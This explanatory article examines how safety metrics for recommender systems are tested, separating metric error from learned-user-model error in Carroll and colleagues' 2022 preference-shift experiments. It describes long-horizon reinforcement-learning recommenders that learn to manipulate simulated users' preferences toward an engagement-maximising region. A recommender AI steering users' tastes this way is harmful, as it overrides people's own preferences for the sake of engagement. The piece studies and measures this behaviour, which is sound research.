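# Oracle training and training in a learned user simulator: separating metric error from model error in tests of recommender safety metrics

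## Why a test of a safety metric is also a test of the user model

A recommender system is software that picks items, such as videos, news stories or products, from a large catalogue and shows them to a user. The set of items it shows at one step is a *slate*. The user chooses something from the slate, and the system records the choice and shows another slate. A *policy* is the rule that selects the next slate based on the history of what the user saw and chose.

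Most recommenders are designed to increase *engagement*, which on a real platform means measures such as clicks and watch time. Researchers who study how recommenders affect people need a more exact definition, so engagement here means the value a user gets from the chosen item, judged by a stated set of preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers u_t and the chosen item as another list x_t. It defines engagement as their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is high when the item fits the user's preferences and negative when it goes against them. The set of preferences has to be stated because the same item can be judged by the preferences a user has today or by those the same user had a year ago.

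Preferences are indexed by time because they change, partly in response to what a recommender shows. A *preference shift* is any such change over the course of using a recommender. In the slides for their conference talk, Carroll and colleagues place news preferences on a line from dry journalism to sensationalised news and show how one group of users moves along it under different policies. Researchers have proposed metrics to flag harmful shifts. Testing these metrics is hard because the preferences they need are not recorded and must be inferred using a model of the user.

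### What engagement misses

A *myopic* policy picks the slate with the highest expected engagement right now. A long-horizon policy maximises total engagement over many steps, usually by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It can increase that total by giving up a little engagement today if doing so makes the user easier to please later. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll and colleagues mention that the catalogue may hold more content for them, and that a strong taste for one kind of content yields more engagement than a weak one.

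Suppose a user mildly likes long reporting, so each such article yields an engagement of 1 and each sensational story yields 0.5. After three sensational stories in a row, the user develops a strong taste for them, and each later one yields 3. Over ten visits, showing reporting every time yields a total of 10, while showing sensational stories every time yields 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 3 = 22.5. A myopic policy compares 1 with 0.5 on the first visit and keeps showing reporting. A long-horizon policy that has tried both courses in training chooses sensational stories because their total is higher, and so changes the user's taste without being instructed to.

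*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) reports this behaviour in a small simulation of media recommendation. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned a policy that altered the simulated users' content preferences. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in deployed systems. A myopic policy has no incentive to plan such a shift, but it is not guaranteed to be safe, because it can still push users in a systematic and unwelcome direction as a by-product of serving them.

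The engagement total measures none of this, because it scores each item by the preferences the user holds when choosing. Once the user in the invented example has shifted, sensational stories score 3 each because the user now wants them. Carroll and colleagues call such measures "preference-change-agnostic". A system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still look good as long as the person stayed engaged. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make the same complaint about AI alignment in general. If success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that has moulded its users' wants to suit itself can score as well as one that respects them.

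If we score the ten visits again by the user's original preferences, ten articles of reporting still earn 10 but ten sensational stories earn 5, so the order of the two policies reverses. A *safe-shift metric* likewise scores the items a user chose under the policy by how well they suit the preferences the user would have had under some trusted course of change. The trusted course could be no change at all, or it could be the drift that users would undergo if they saw random slates, which Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts.

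Either choice is open to dispute. People acquire tastes they are glad to have, so a metric that flags every departure from their old tastes will penalise harmless policies along with harmful ones, as Carroll and colleagues concede about their own proposal. A safe-shift metric can therefore be wrong even when all its inputs are correct, and a test of the metric should detect this kind of error.

### What a log of clicks leaves out

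A platform computing a safe-shift metric works from a log of slates and choices. The metric depends on the user's preferences and on what those preferences would have been under a different policy, and the log contains neither.

Choices are poor evidence of preferences. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommenders and authenticity, draws on the economist Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that nobody can infer a person's preferences from their actions alone. Someone may watch a video because the thumbnail caught their eye and have no preference for videos of that sort, and a recommender with only behavioural signals cannot distinguish this from real liking. The problem is also statistical, because a person with strong tastes who clicks carelessly can leave the same record as a person with weak tastes who clicks carefully.

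Carroll and colleagues deal with this by assuming a *choice model*, a fixed rule that links a user's current preferences and the slate to the item chosen. They argue that inferring preferences from choices looks too difficult without an assumption of this kind. Even with a choice model, different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices. Asking people directly would help, but only partly. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people's reported preferences changed with the wording of a question, or with whether they had to choose, rate or price the options.

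The counterfactual preferences are even harder to observe. Each user has only one history, under the policy that was running, and no log shows how the same person would have behaved under another. A platform can give two groups of users different policies in an A/B test and compare the averages. But Balog and Zhai (2024) point out in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* that live tests cannot cover a hypothetical system that real users have no way to use, and that a bad system can leave users with a bad impression of the product. The objection is stronger for a policy that might manipulate people, because the test could cause the harm it is meant to detect. The test would also give the platform more click data without revealing users' preferences.

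The users in a log have already spent time with an earlier recommender. If that recommender pushed their preferences to an extreme, a forecast that starts from their current preferences will miss part of the damage. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimate users' initial preferences from their later choices, then simulate how those preferences would have changed under a different policy.

Researchers estimate all of this with a *learned user model*, which they fit to past interactions collected under an earlier *logging policy*. Given a history of slates and choices, the model returns probabilities for the user's current preferences and for the next choice. To predict what would happen under a new policy, researchers have the policy produce a slate, draw a choice from the model's probabilities, add both to the history, and repeat. Doing this once for the new policy and once for the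 trusted course of change gives everything needed to compute the metric.

It also means that every preference in the calculation is now the model's estimate, and many are based on a history the model itself generated. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommenders built as autonomous agents, warns that small errors in the response model may compound over long simulated interactions and lead to misleading claims about retention, fairness or filter bubbles.

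### Scoring a policy and training one

People use a learned user model either to score a finished policy or to train a new one. In training, the model stands in for the users whose reactions the policy learns from, and a model in this role is called a *user simulator*. Balog and Zhai distinguish evaluation from generating training data, and stress that the requirements for a simulator depend on its purpose.

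When a user model is used for scoring, it only needs to be accurate about the few policies being compared. When it is used for training, it has to simulate responses to every policy the learner tries, including some that produce histories unlike any in the log. Training also favors policies with high scores, even when those scores come from errors in the model, a problem known as *simulator exploitation*.

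For each job there is an ideal version, in which the researcher has access to the true *user dynamics*, the process by which a user's internal state changes in response to slates. Carroll and colleagues supply the names:

- *Oracle evaluation* computes a metric with the true user dynamics, and *estimated evaluation* computes the same metric with the learned user model.
- In *oracle training* a policy learns by interacting with the ground-truth users, and in *training in simulation* it learns by interacting with the learned user model.

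Researchers can combine either type of training with either type of evaluation. Training a policy in simulation and then giving it an oracle evaluation shows how it scores on the metric with the ground-truth users. Training on the ground-truth users and then scoring with the learned model shows how inaccurate the model's scoring is, without any effect from training in simulation. If a researcher changes both the training and the evaluation at once, a bad result could come from either.

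*SimRec* (2026), which presents a system that learns to search, ask questions and recommend through simulated interaction, illustrates how little one can conclude without an oracle. The experimenters swapped the language model that played the user and kept everything else the same. Switching from Qwen3.6-Plus to Kimi-K2.6 raised one measure of success, Recall@100, by 0.78 percentage points and lowered another, Hit@1, by 1.66. Switching to GLM-5.1 instead improved all three reported measures. The choice of simulated user clearly mattered, but, as the paper acknowledges, these results could not directly establish which of the three language models gave the most faithful feedback.

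### Two errors in one number

Take any policy, and let V be the value that the metric should capture: how good the policy is once one counts what it does to its users' preferences. Let T be the metric's score under the true dynamics, and L its score under the learned user model. The *metric error* is T − V. The *model error* is L − T. It follows at once that L = V + (T − V) + (L − T), or in words:

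**estimated score = value the metric should capture + metric error + model error**

This split holds by definition, and it is useful because the two errors need different repairs. If the metric error is large, the repair is to define the metric differently, perhaps with another trusted course of change. If the model error is large, the repair is to collect more varied data or fit a better model, and the metric may be fine as it stands. The estimated score alone does not separate the two errors. Suppose a policy scores well on a metric, but most people would call the policy manipulative on inspection. The metric may fail to detect manipulation, or the model may be wrong about what the users would otherwise have wanted, and the score does not show which. Carroll and colleagues call this a confound in the test of their metrics.

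Training in simulation changes which policy the equation applies to, but adds no term to it. A policy trained on the learned user model will generally differ from one trained on the true users, and each policy has its own value, metric error and model error.

Oracle evaluation sets the model error to zero, because the metric now runs on the true dynamics and L equals T. The result is still a single number, the sum of V and the metric error. The true dynamics describe how preferences change, but which changes are bad is a question of value that no amount of data on the dynamics can answer. A researcher with an oracle therefore still needs an independent judgement that one policy is worse than another. The researcher can then check whether the metric agrees, but the check is only as reliable as that judgement.

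An oracle evaluation is possible only for simulated users that a researcher has built, because nobody knows the true dynamics of real people.

### When the order of two policies flips

For many purposes, a metric's exact score doesn't matter. A platform choosing which of two policies to deploy can use a metric that is very inaccurate for both, as long as it ranks them correctly. Balog and Zhai set the same standard for simulators used to compare systems. The systems need only rank in the same order with simulated users as with human users.

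Write m for the model error, so that L = T + m for each policy. Subtracting the equation for policy B from the equation for policy A gives

L(A) − L(B) = [T(A) − T(B)] + [m(A) − m(B)].

The estimated gap is the gap under the true dynamics plus the difference between the two model errors. The order of the policies flips when that difference has the opposite sign to the true-dynamics gap and is larger in size. A model error that is the same for both policies cancels, however large it is, but an error too small to notice in either score can reverse the order of two policies that have similar scores under the true dynamics. The gap under the true dynamics can be split in the same way, into the gap in value plus the difference between the metric errors.

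For example, suppose policy A is worth 6 and policy B is worth 2. A researcher who is confident that A is better tests whether a good metric and a bad one each rank A above B.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value the metric should capture | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Good metric, true dynamics | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Good metric, learned model | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Bad metric, true dynamics | 3 | 4 | −1 |
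| Bad metric, learned model | 5 | 3 | +2 |

The good metric has no metric error, but under the learned model it comes out 1 too low for A and 3.5 too high for B. These model errors shift the gap between A and B by −4.5, from its true value of +4 to −0.5. The metric therefore scores B higher and fails the test solely because of model error.

The bad metric undervalues A by 3 and overvalues B by 2, so under the true dynamics it wrongly scores A 1 point below B. The learned model happens to err by +2 for A and −1 for B, which raises A by 3 relative to B. The metric therefore passes by luck, with scores of 5 for A and 3 for B that look fairly close to the true values.

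The same model can make B look too good under one metric and too bad under the other because the metrics depend on different outputs of the model. One may use its estimate of a user's initial preferences and another its forecast under random slates, and the errors in these outputs can be unrelated.

With estimated evaluation alone, the researcher would discard the good metric and keep the bad one. The mistake might not surface until someone fitted a better user model. The model errors would then shrink and the bad metric would start to rank B as better, but the researcher would probably blame the new model, even though it was the only part that had improved. Oracle evaluation avoids this mistake because it compares 6 with 2 and 3 with 4.

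How often real model errors are similar enough to cancel is an empirical question. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured something close to this for opinion surveys. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with those of real people in each country. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of that shared part was constant across countries, so it cancelled when one country's result was subtracted from another's. The average error was 0.199 for the share of people in one country who chose an answer and 0.166 for the difference in that share between two countries, so cancellation removed some of the error but left most of it.

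One substitute for an oracle is to fit several user models and trust them where they agree. In the same experiment, disagreement among Zerhoudi's simulators was a fairly good warning that an estimate was invalid, and a better one for differences between countries than for single countries. But disagreement can't reveal an error that all the simulators share.

Recommendation tests differ from the survey tests because they compare policies rather than countries, and each policy leads its users into different histories. The evidence for recommendation is less reassuring. *UserArena* (2026) compared the simulated gap in click-through rate between two ranking policies with the gap from a live A/B test. In six of the simulators, the simulated gap was between 0.004 and 0.713 times the real one, so the difference in model errors cancelled between 29% and 99.6% of the true gap. These simulators still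 met the ranking condition and put the policies in the right order, though in the worst case only barely.

*UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing conversational recommenders, generated 100 artificial dialogues for each pairing of a simulator with a recommender, and the simulators disagreed substantially about which recommenders were better. When two simulators rank the same two systems in opposite orders on the same measure, at least one ranking is wrong, unless the systems are tied or the sample of dialogues was too small. Zerhoudi writes that a bias that was constant across interactive systems would cancel when the systems are compared, but that one has to test whether a simulator's bias is similar enough from one system to the next.

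## The 2022 experiment: simulated users, metrics and the learned model

For their oracle evaluations, Carroll and colleagues simulated users who could react to new policies and whose true preferences the experimenters could look up.

Earlier researchers also simulated users, but they drew conclusions about recommenders directly from the rules they had written for those users. Carroll and colleagues use their hand-written users only as the ground truth to check against. They fit their learned user model to slates and choices, which a real platform would also have, but the model gets some extra help that affects how far the results generalize.

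### Users on a circle

The experiment represents a user's preferences and each item as unit vectors in a plane, so a single angle describes each. Engagement is the inner product of the two vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the item points the same way as the preferences, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The experiment divides the circle into 36 bins of 10 degrees and spreads the catalogue evenly over them.

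A slate here is described by the share of items from each bin. Carroll and colleagues let the policies being trained choose among only six slates to make training easier. In each slate, the shares follow a bell curve around the circle with a standard deviation of 60 degrees.

Users choose by a logit rule, a standard form in economics:

P(choose x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β · x·u)

Here u is the user's current preference, and β sets how consistently the user follows it. With β at 0, the user picks items at random according to their shares, and with a very large β, the user almost always takes the best match on offer. The user has to choose an item from every slate. Carroll and colleagues admit this is unrealistic and suggest adding a "no choice" option to each one.

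The value of β depends on where the user's preference lies on the circle. It has a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 at 270 degrees, which creates an incentive to manipulate users. When a slate contains every kind of item equally, a user at 80 degrees has an average engagement of about 0.45 per step under the logit rule, because many of their choices are poorly matched to their preference. A user at 270 degrees averages about 0.86. If the recommender instead centres a slate with a 60-degree spread on each user's preference, the averages become roughly 0.74 and 0.89. The gap is narrower but remains at every step, so a policy that maximises total engagement gains by moving users to 270 degrees.

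Carroll and colleagues point out that we cannot infer from this extra engagement whether users are better off at 270. They also say that they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon policy would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings need not have this property. The experiment therefore cannot be used to estimate how common manipulation is, but it can test whether a metric detects manipulation when it happens.

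All users start near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20. That puts the average user 50 degrees from the weaker peak and 140 degrees from the stronger one.

### How the users' preferences move

After seeing a slate, a user forms an expectation about future slates by cubing each bin's share and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. If a slate were 60% one kind of item and 40% another, the user would expect about 77% and 23% next time. The cubing represents availability bias, the tendency to overestimate whatever comes easily to mind.

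The user then drifts towards preferences that would be convenient given those expectations. The idea comes from Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, an economic theory in which people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. In the adapted version, a user scores each candidate preference u′ as

V(u′) = expected value of [λ × engagement judged by the current preference + (1 − λ) × engagement judged by u′]

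and moves to u′ with a probability proportional to the exponential of this score, multiplied by a constant. The weight λ is 0.9, so users care mostly about what their present selves would think of the items they end up with.

Current preferences restrain the drift only if the user picks the next item *using the candidate preference*, which is easy to miss in the formula as printed. If the next item were a random draw from the expected slate, the first term would be the same for every candidate and would not affect the outcome. Bernheim and colleagues state this condition explicitly in their original rule, and the attractors that Carroll and colleagues describe also require it.

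On that reading, a typical user at 130 degrees who expects an even mix of items, as under random slates, will find moving to 80 degrees much more attractive than moving to 270. Moving to 80 scores about 0.30, because the items the user would choose there still suit the present self fairly well. Moving to 270 scores about −0.51, because the user would consistently choose items that the present self dislikes.

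Now suppose the user expects only items at 270. Every candidate scores equally badly by the current preference, so the remaining 10% of the weight decides between them. A move to 270 scores −0.59, staying at 130 scores −0.77 and a move to 80 scores −0.79. Because the gaps are small and the user's move is partly random, one slate changes the odds only a little. But a recommender that keeps showing such items can pull users to preferences they would have been unlikely to reach without it.

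Once users arrive at a peak, they tend to stay there. Bernheim and colleagues prove a related result for a "naive" decision-maker, who picks the next worldview as if it would last forever. This decision-maker switches only to a worldview whose best action scores higher by its own standard, so with finitely many actions the switching must stop. The proof does not cover the simulated users, because they choose with some randomness, but they have a similar tendency to settle.

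### Measuring the distance from a safe shift

The safe-shift metrics compare two judgements of the same items. Let x_t be the item that a user chose at step t under the policy, u_t the user's preference at that step, and u_t^safe the preference the user would have had under a trusted course of change. The distance is

D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe]

where E is an average over the randomness in the users and the policy. Carroll and colleagues compute one distance with u_t^safe fixed at the initial preference, and a second with u_t^safe following the natural preference shifts.

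For example, a user starts at 130 degrees, the policy moves them to 270, and they pick an item at 270. The item is worth 1 by their current preference, so plain engagement records a perfect match. By their initial preference it is worth cos(140°) = −0.77, so this step adds 1.77 to the first distance. If the user would have drifted to 80 degrees under random slates, the item is worth cos(190°) = −0.98 by that natural preference, and the step adds 1.98 to the second distance.

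Both baselines have known weaknesses. Minimising only the first distance would mean trying to keep people's tastes fixed, which Carroll and colleagues do not want either. The second baseline uses random slates to stand in for an ideal they cannot measure, which is how preferences would change if the user could see and process all available content without a recommender selecting from it. Random slates at least remove the recommender's ability to steer preferences.

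D is a distance only in a loose sense, because it compares preferences through the items a user chose. Suppose the same user, now at 270 degrees, picks an item at 200 degrees, halfway between the old preference and the new one. The item has a value of 0.34 under both preferences, so the step adds nothing to D even though the user has moved by 140 degrees. D can also be negative, when the chosen items suit the trusted preferences better than the current ones. These would be metric errors, not model errors.

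To train a *penalised policy*, Carroll and colleagues subtract both distances, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, from the engagement total. Each distance contains the engagement term itself, so after collecting terms the objective at each step is

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × engagement by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement by natural preferences.

The experiment gives the three terms equal weight (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3). The penalised policy therefore favours items that the user would value under all three sets of preferences: present, original and naturally drifted. The published pseudocode adds the distance to the reward, whereas the derivation subtracts it. An implementation that followed the pseudocode would reward the shifts that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

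Carroll and colleagues treat the sum of the three scores as a better proxy for true value than any single score. They describe this as hedging between several reasonable definitions of value and don't claim to have found the right one.

A shorter 2021 version, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, frames the comparison around a "safe policy". The 2022 version uses "safe shifts" instead, which allows baselines that no policy would produce. One such baseline assumes that users never change, which no policy would achieve because the simulated users drift even when they see random slates.

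### The confound and the four hypotheses

Carroll and colleagues make two claims about their metrics. H1 is that the metrics identify policies that will cause potentially unwanted preference shifts. H2 is that adding the metrics to the training objective produces better-behaved policies.

With real users, a test of H1 would have to use estimated evaluation, and a test of H2 would probably also involve training the policy in simulation. Errors in the user model would then affect the conclusions about the metrics. Carroll and colleagues call this problem the "learned human model confound" and address it by splitting each claim in two and testing it first with access to the true dynamics.

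| | With the true user dynamics | With the learned user model |
|---|---|---|
| The metrics flag potentially unwanted shifts | H1.1, tested by oracle evaluation | H1.2, tested by estimated evaluation |
| Penalising with the metrics curbs such shifts | H2.1, tested by oracle training | H2.2, tested by training in simulation |

If H1.1 failed, the metric would be at fault, because no learned model is involved. If H1.1 held and H1.2 failed, the learned model would be the likely cause. H2.1 predicts only that penalised long-horizon policies should avoid the *most extreme* unwanted shifts.

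Carroll and colleagues judge informally which shifts are unwanted, by plotting the preferences of a group of users over time and looking at the result. A policy seems concerning to them if it gathers all the users in one narrow region, far from where they began, and they ask the reader to imagine that the circle is a political axis.

Carroll and colleagues train a myopic and a long-horizon version of each policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, changing only the discount factor. This factor sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the present one, and is 0 for the myopic policies and 0.99 for the long-horizon ones.

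### The best possible estimates

In their oracle evaluation, Carroll and colleagues use the true rules for how users choose and change, but they still infer each user's preferences from the slates and choices. The result is a probability for each possible preference.

The experiment uses a *hidden Markov model*, which describes a state that changes over time and can't be observed directly. The next state depends on the present one, and each state produces something observable. Here the hidden state is the user's preference and expectations about future slates, and the observation is the user's choice. The model is non-homogeneous, meaning its dynamics differ from step to step, because the slate also affects how the state changes and the policy selects slates based on the history.

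Inference alternates between two steps. The first multiplies the current probability of each hidden state by the probability that a user in that state would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The second uses the dynamics to predict where a user in each state is likely to go next.

For example, suppose a user is equally likely to be at 80 or 270 degrees, and picks an item at 270 from an even slate. A user at 270 would have about a 13.4% chance of picking from that bin, and a user at 80 about a 0.8% chance, so the first step raises the probability of 270 from 50% to 94%. The second step then spreads the probability of each position over the preferences that a user there might adopt next.

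One can forecast further ahead by repeating the second step without new choices, using the slates that the new policy would show. A calculation called smoothing works backwards, using later choices to estimate the user's initial preference.

Exact inference applies Bayes' rule with the right model, so no method using the same log can make better probabilistic forecasts on average. It can still be quite wrong about an individual who happens to click carelessly. Such mistakes should largely average out over many users, so exact inference can serve as the oracle for a metric that averages over 1,000 trajectories. It also sets a fair ceiling for the learned model, because both use the same visible evidence.

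### A user model learned from choices

The learned user model has to do the same job without access to the dynamics. Carroll and colleagues use a small two-layer transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences. They simulate 10,000 histories of ten steps each, train the model on 7,500 and test it on the other 2,500.

The network takes a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preference, a weighted mixture of four bell curves on the circle. The choice model uses this distribution and the next slate to compute a probability for each item. Training adjusts the network to make the items users chose more probable. It never uses the correct preferences, so the network learns about preferences only to the extent that this helps it predict choices.

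To forecast the effects of a new policy, Carroll and colleagues alternate between taking a slate from the policy and randomly sampling a choice from the model. They run this procedure, which they call Algorithm 1, many times and average the predicted beliefs. Each sampled choice makes the simulated history fit some kinds of user better than others, so each run amounts to drawing one plausible user and simulating that user over time.

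Computing a metric for a particular user also requires the user's initial and natural preferences. A second network learns to estimate the initial preference by predicting the user's first choice from later ones. Its input must exclude the first choice, which it could otherwise copy. Carroll and colleagues then account for the first choice by multiplying the network's estimate by the probability of that choice under the choice model.

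Natural preferences are harder to estimate, because no one appears in the log under two policies. A third network learns to reconstruct users' *actual* histories from their estimated initial preferences, in the hope that it can do the same for a history that never happened. With the random baseline, slates are the same at every step regardless of what the user does, so the network can predict natural preferences at any step without simulating choices. This would not work for a safe policy that responded to its users.

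How good are the estimates? Carroll and colleagues report the comparison in charts and in words, and the verdict depends on the task:

- For a user's *next preference*, the learned model performs about as well as exact inference on the held-out histories.
- For the *initial preference*, its loss, a measure of how much probability it failed to give to the truth, is slightly higher than that of exact inference. Its accuracy comes out very slightly higher, which Carroll and colleagues put down to chance.
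- For the *natural preferences of individual users*, given histories collected under the logging policy, it does somewhat worse than on the other tasks.

The last result is the most relevant to the safe-shift metrics because one of them depends on this estimate. Carroll and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. The calculation uses an initial preference that is itself only estimated approximately, and the model must predict behaviour under a policy other than the one that produced its training data. The forecast looks better for the population as a whole. When they used the learned model to simulate 1,000 users under random slates, starting from no history, the spread of preferences over time resembled that of 1,000 ground-truth users.

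They also tested the effect of a wrong choice model by giving the network incorrect values of β around the circle. Its predictions stayed close to those of exact inference, though the results worsened as the errors in β grew. The error in predicting *choices* rose along with the error in the choice model. Since a platform can measure how well it predicts choices, it could use that measurement to compare candidate choice models. The test was mild, however, because the wrong model still had the right logit form and differed from the truth only in its values of β.

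### Why different beliefs can fit the same choices

A model that predicts choices well can still estimate preferences poorly. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an essay on statistical models with hidden quantities, illustrates the general point with smoking and cancer. Most training methods maximise predictive accuracy, but a researcher may want to know whether the model's coefficient for smoking is large and positive rather than who will get cancer.

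A small example shows the difficulty for preferences. Suppose a slate contains equal numbers of items at 0 and 180 degrees. A user whose preference is at 90 degrees is indifferent between the two kinds and picks each half the time. A model that assigns equal probability to the user's preference being at 0 or at 180, and treats users at both places as equally consistent, also predicts an even split. The user has no preference between the items in the first case but a strong one, which the model hasn't yet identified, in the second. As long as the model predicts a single choice, no amount of data from this slate can distinguish the two cases.

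More varied slates help distinguish the two beliefs. If a slate offers items at 90 and 270 degrees, the first belief predicts that the user will usually pick 90, while the second still predicts an even split. A series of choices by the same user also helps, because someone at 0 will keep picking 0. A recommender that shows everyone a narrow range of items provides much less of this evidence.

The choice rule creates a second ambiguity because it multiplies the preference by β. If preferences could vary in strength, doubling a user's preference and halving β would double the engagement without changing any choice probability. This is the exact form of the earlier problem of the careless person with strong tastes. Carroll and colleagues avoid it by fixing every preference at length 1 and giving the model the value of β.

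They acknowledge that the correct belief may be impossible to identify from choices, but report that this caused no trouble in their experiments. They attribute this to their starting assumption, a mixture of a few bell curves, which they consider good enough to steer the network towards sensible beliefs. This is plausible here because the users' initial preferences follow a bell curve. They could also confirm that the beliefs were sensible by comparing them with the users' true preferences, whereas a platform could check only how well its model predicted clicks.

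### What the learned model did not have to learn

The network gets the most help from the choice model. Except in the misspecification test, it receives the true logit rule and the true value of β at every point on the circle. The β values also reveal much about the dynamics, because the peaks in β create the attractors at 80 and 270 degrees.

Carroll and colleagues also considered learning the choice rule. The Baum–Welch algorithm can learn both the hidden dynamics and how hidden states produce observations, but they say it assumes linear dynamics and a known number of hidden dimensions, and they expect neither assumption to hold for real users. They consider it an improvement to assume only the choice rule, because the earlier studies of preference shift they know of assumed all of the dynamics.

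The training data also help the model. Half of the histories come from a policy that shows an even slate 80% of the time, as the random baseline does, and a randomly selected concentrated slate the other 20%. Carroll and colleagues say they wanted to represent a setting where earlier policies were similar but not identical to the safe one. If the policy makes a fresh draw at each step, about 11% of its ten-step histories contain only even slates. These make up around 400 of the 7,500 training histories and are what the random policy would have produced. The model's success at forecasting natural preference shifts is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it first appears.

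The other half of the log comes from a policy that picks a concentrated slate at random, from 36 possible centres and two widths. This half covers every kind of slate but includes hardly any sustained pushes in one direction. Only 7 of the 36 centres lie within 30 degrees of 270, so if the draws are independent, the chance that all ten slates in a ten-step history fall in that range is less than one in ten million. Users who have reached 270 should also be fairly scarce in the log, because random slates tend to leave people near 80.

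A policy trained to maximise engagement might produce such histories. The learned model may still be accurate on them, since in the true dynamics each change depends only on the user's present state and the latest slate, and a network could learn the individual steps and chain them together. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful for a different reason: real platforms usually have data from many deployed policies. They add that this works only if the new policy's histories are not too different from those in the log. The model has the most training data near the safe baseline and the least near the manipulative policies that the metrics are supposed to catch.

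## What the metrics showed with the true user dynamics

Carroll and colleagues first tested the metrics without the learned user model. They trained four recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them with the rules those users actually follow.

### Training on the ground-truth users

All four policies learn by PPO. In each round, the current policy serves simulated users for 1,200 steps. The algorithm compares the reward that followed each slate with an estimate of the reward the policy usually gets from that point on. It then makes slates whose reward exceeded the estimate more likely and the others less likely, while discouraging large changes in a single round. Each training run took under half an hour on a laptop.

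The policies have a memory of the interaction so far. They also receive exact-inference estimates of the user's current, initial and natural preferences, which no platform could supply. Carroll and colleagues added the estimates to speed up training and note that they do not change which policy is optimal. They may still affect which policy a short training run finds.

None of the six available slates is the even slate that defines natural preference shifts, so a penalised policy can't score well just by copying the random recommender. The appendix lists the slates' centres as 0, 60, ..., 260 and 320 degrees, which are not evenly spaced. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the right centres, and the guess could matter because a slate centred on 260 degrees pulls users towards the 270-degree peak more directly than slates centred on 240 and 300 do.

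In the results, "RL" refers to the long-horizon policies. Their discount factor is 0.99, so a reward nine steps ahead counts 91% as much as an immediate one, and over a ten-step history these policies come close to maximising the undiscounted total reward. The myopic policies use the same code with the discount factor set to 0.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had earlier used that setting in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* and found that it does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In one of their tests, an action lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next step. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should never take that action, and simple learners almost never did. But when an outer training loop repeatedly copied the most successful of several such learners, the resulting learners often took it. So did Q-learning with no outer loop,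 in three runs out of five. Carroll and colleagues describe no outer loop and use a different algorithm, so their myopic policies may well be short-sighted, but the discount factor alone doesn't establish this.

### Four policies and three scores

Carroll and colleagues ran each trained policy on 1,000 simulated histories. For each history, they calculated total engagement separately under the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the natural preferences that random slates would have produced. The table gives the averages.

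| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Unpenalised, RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised, myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised, RL | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

All the standard errors are below 0.1, so the gaps between policies are much too large to come from the random draw of histories. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and PPO can reach different policies from different random starts.

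When trained on engagement alone, the RL policy gets 1.78 more engagement than the myopic policy, but scores 2.07 lower on initial preferences and 3.10 lower on natural preferences. Users near 270 degrees choose more consistently, so a policy that moves them there gets better-matched choices for the remaining steps. But items near 270 degrees match neither the preferences these users started with nor the ones they would have drifted to under random slates, so the choices that raise engagement lower the other two scores.

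The score of −0.08 by initial preferences is a total over a whole history, so it can look neutral even if later choices score badly. Choices that users make before their preferences have shifted much probably count as positive, and later ones cancel them. By the end, users may be choosing items they would have strongly disliked at the start, which a step-by-step score would show.

Penalised training reverses the pattern for RL. Its initial-preference score rises by 6.29 and its natural-preference score by 5.66, while engagement falls by 2.21, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it leaves the penalised RL policy with less engagement than even the unpenalised myopic policy.

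Oddly, the penalised myopic policy earns more engagement than the unpenalised one, 6.20 against 5.71, although its objective gives engagement only a third of the weight. This is possible because a myopic policy maximises each step separately and ignores how its choices affect the user's future state. The unpenalised version presumably takes the best immediate match and lets users drift into states that yield less engagement later. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised version's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, so its extra engagement may be luck.

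### Why penalised training should raise the Sum

The Sum in the last column is almost the same thing as the objective that the penalised policies maximise. Write E for total engagement by current preferences, I for the total by initial preferences and N for the total by natural preferences. The two safe-shift distances are then E − I and E − N, and the experiment's equal weights turn the objective into

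J = E − (E − I)/3 − (E − N)/3 = (E + I + N)/3 = Sum/3.

Dividing by 3 doesn't change which policy is best, and a discount factor of 0.99 changes little over ten steps. For the myopic policy, the identity holds at each step separately.

The penalised RL policy therefore comes first on the score that its training maximised. The unpenalised RL policy has the highest engagement of the four because it was trained to maximise engagement. Both results show that PPO can optimise the objective it is given. Training would also have raised a score that rewarded something arbitrary, such as choosing items from one particular bin, so the rise to 16.05 is not evidence that the Sum measures harm.

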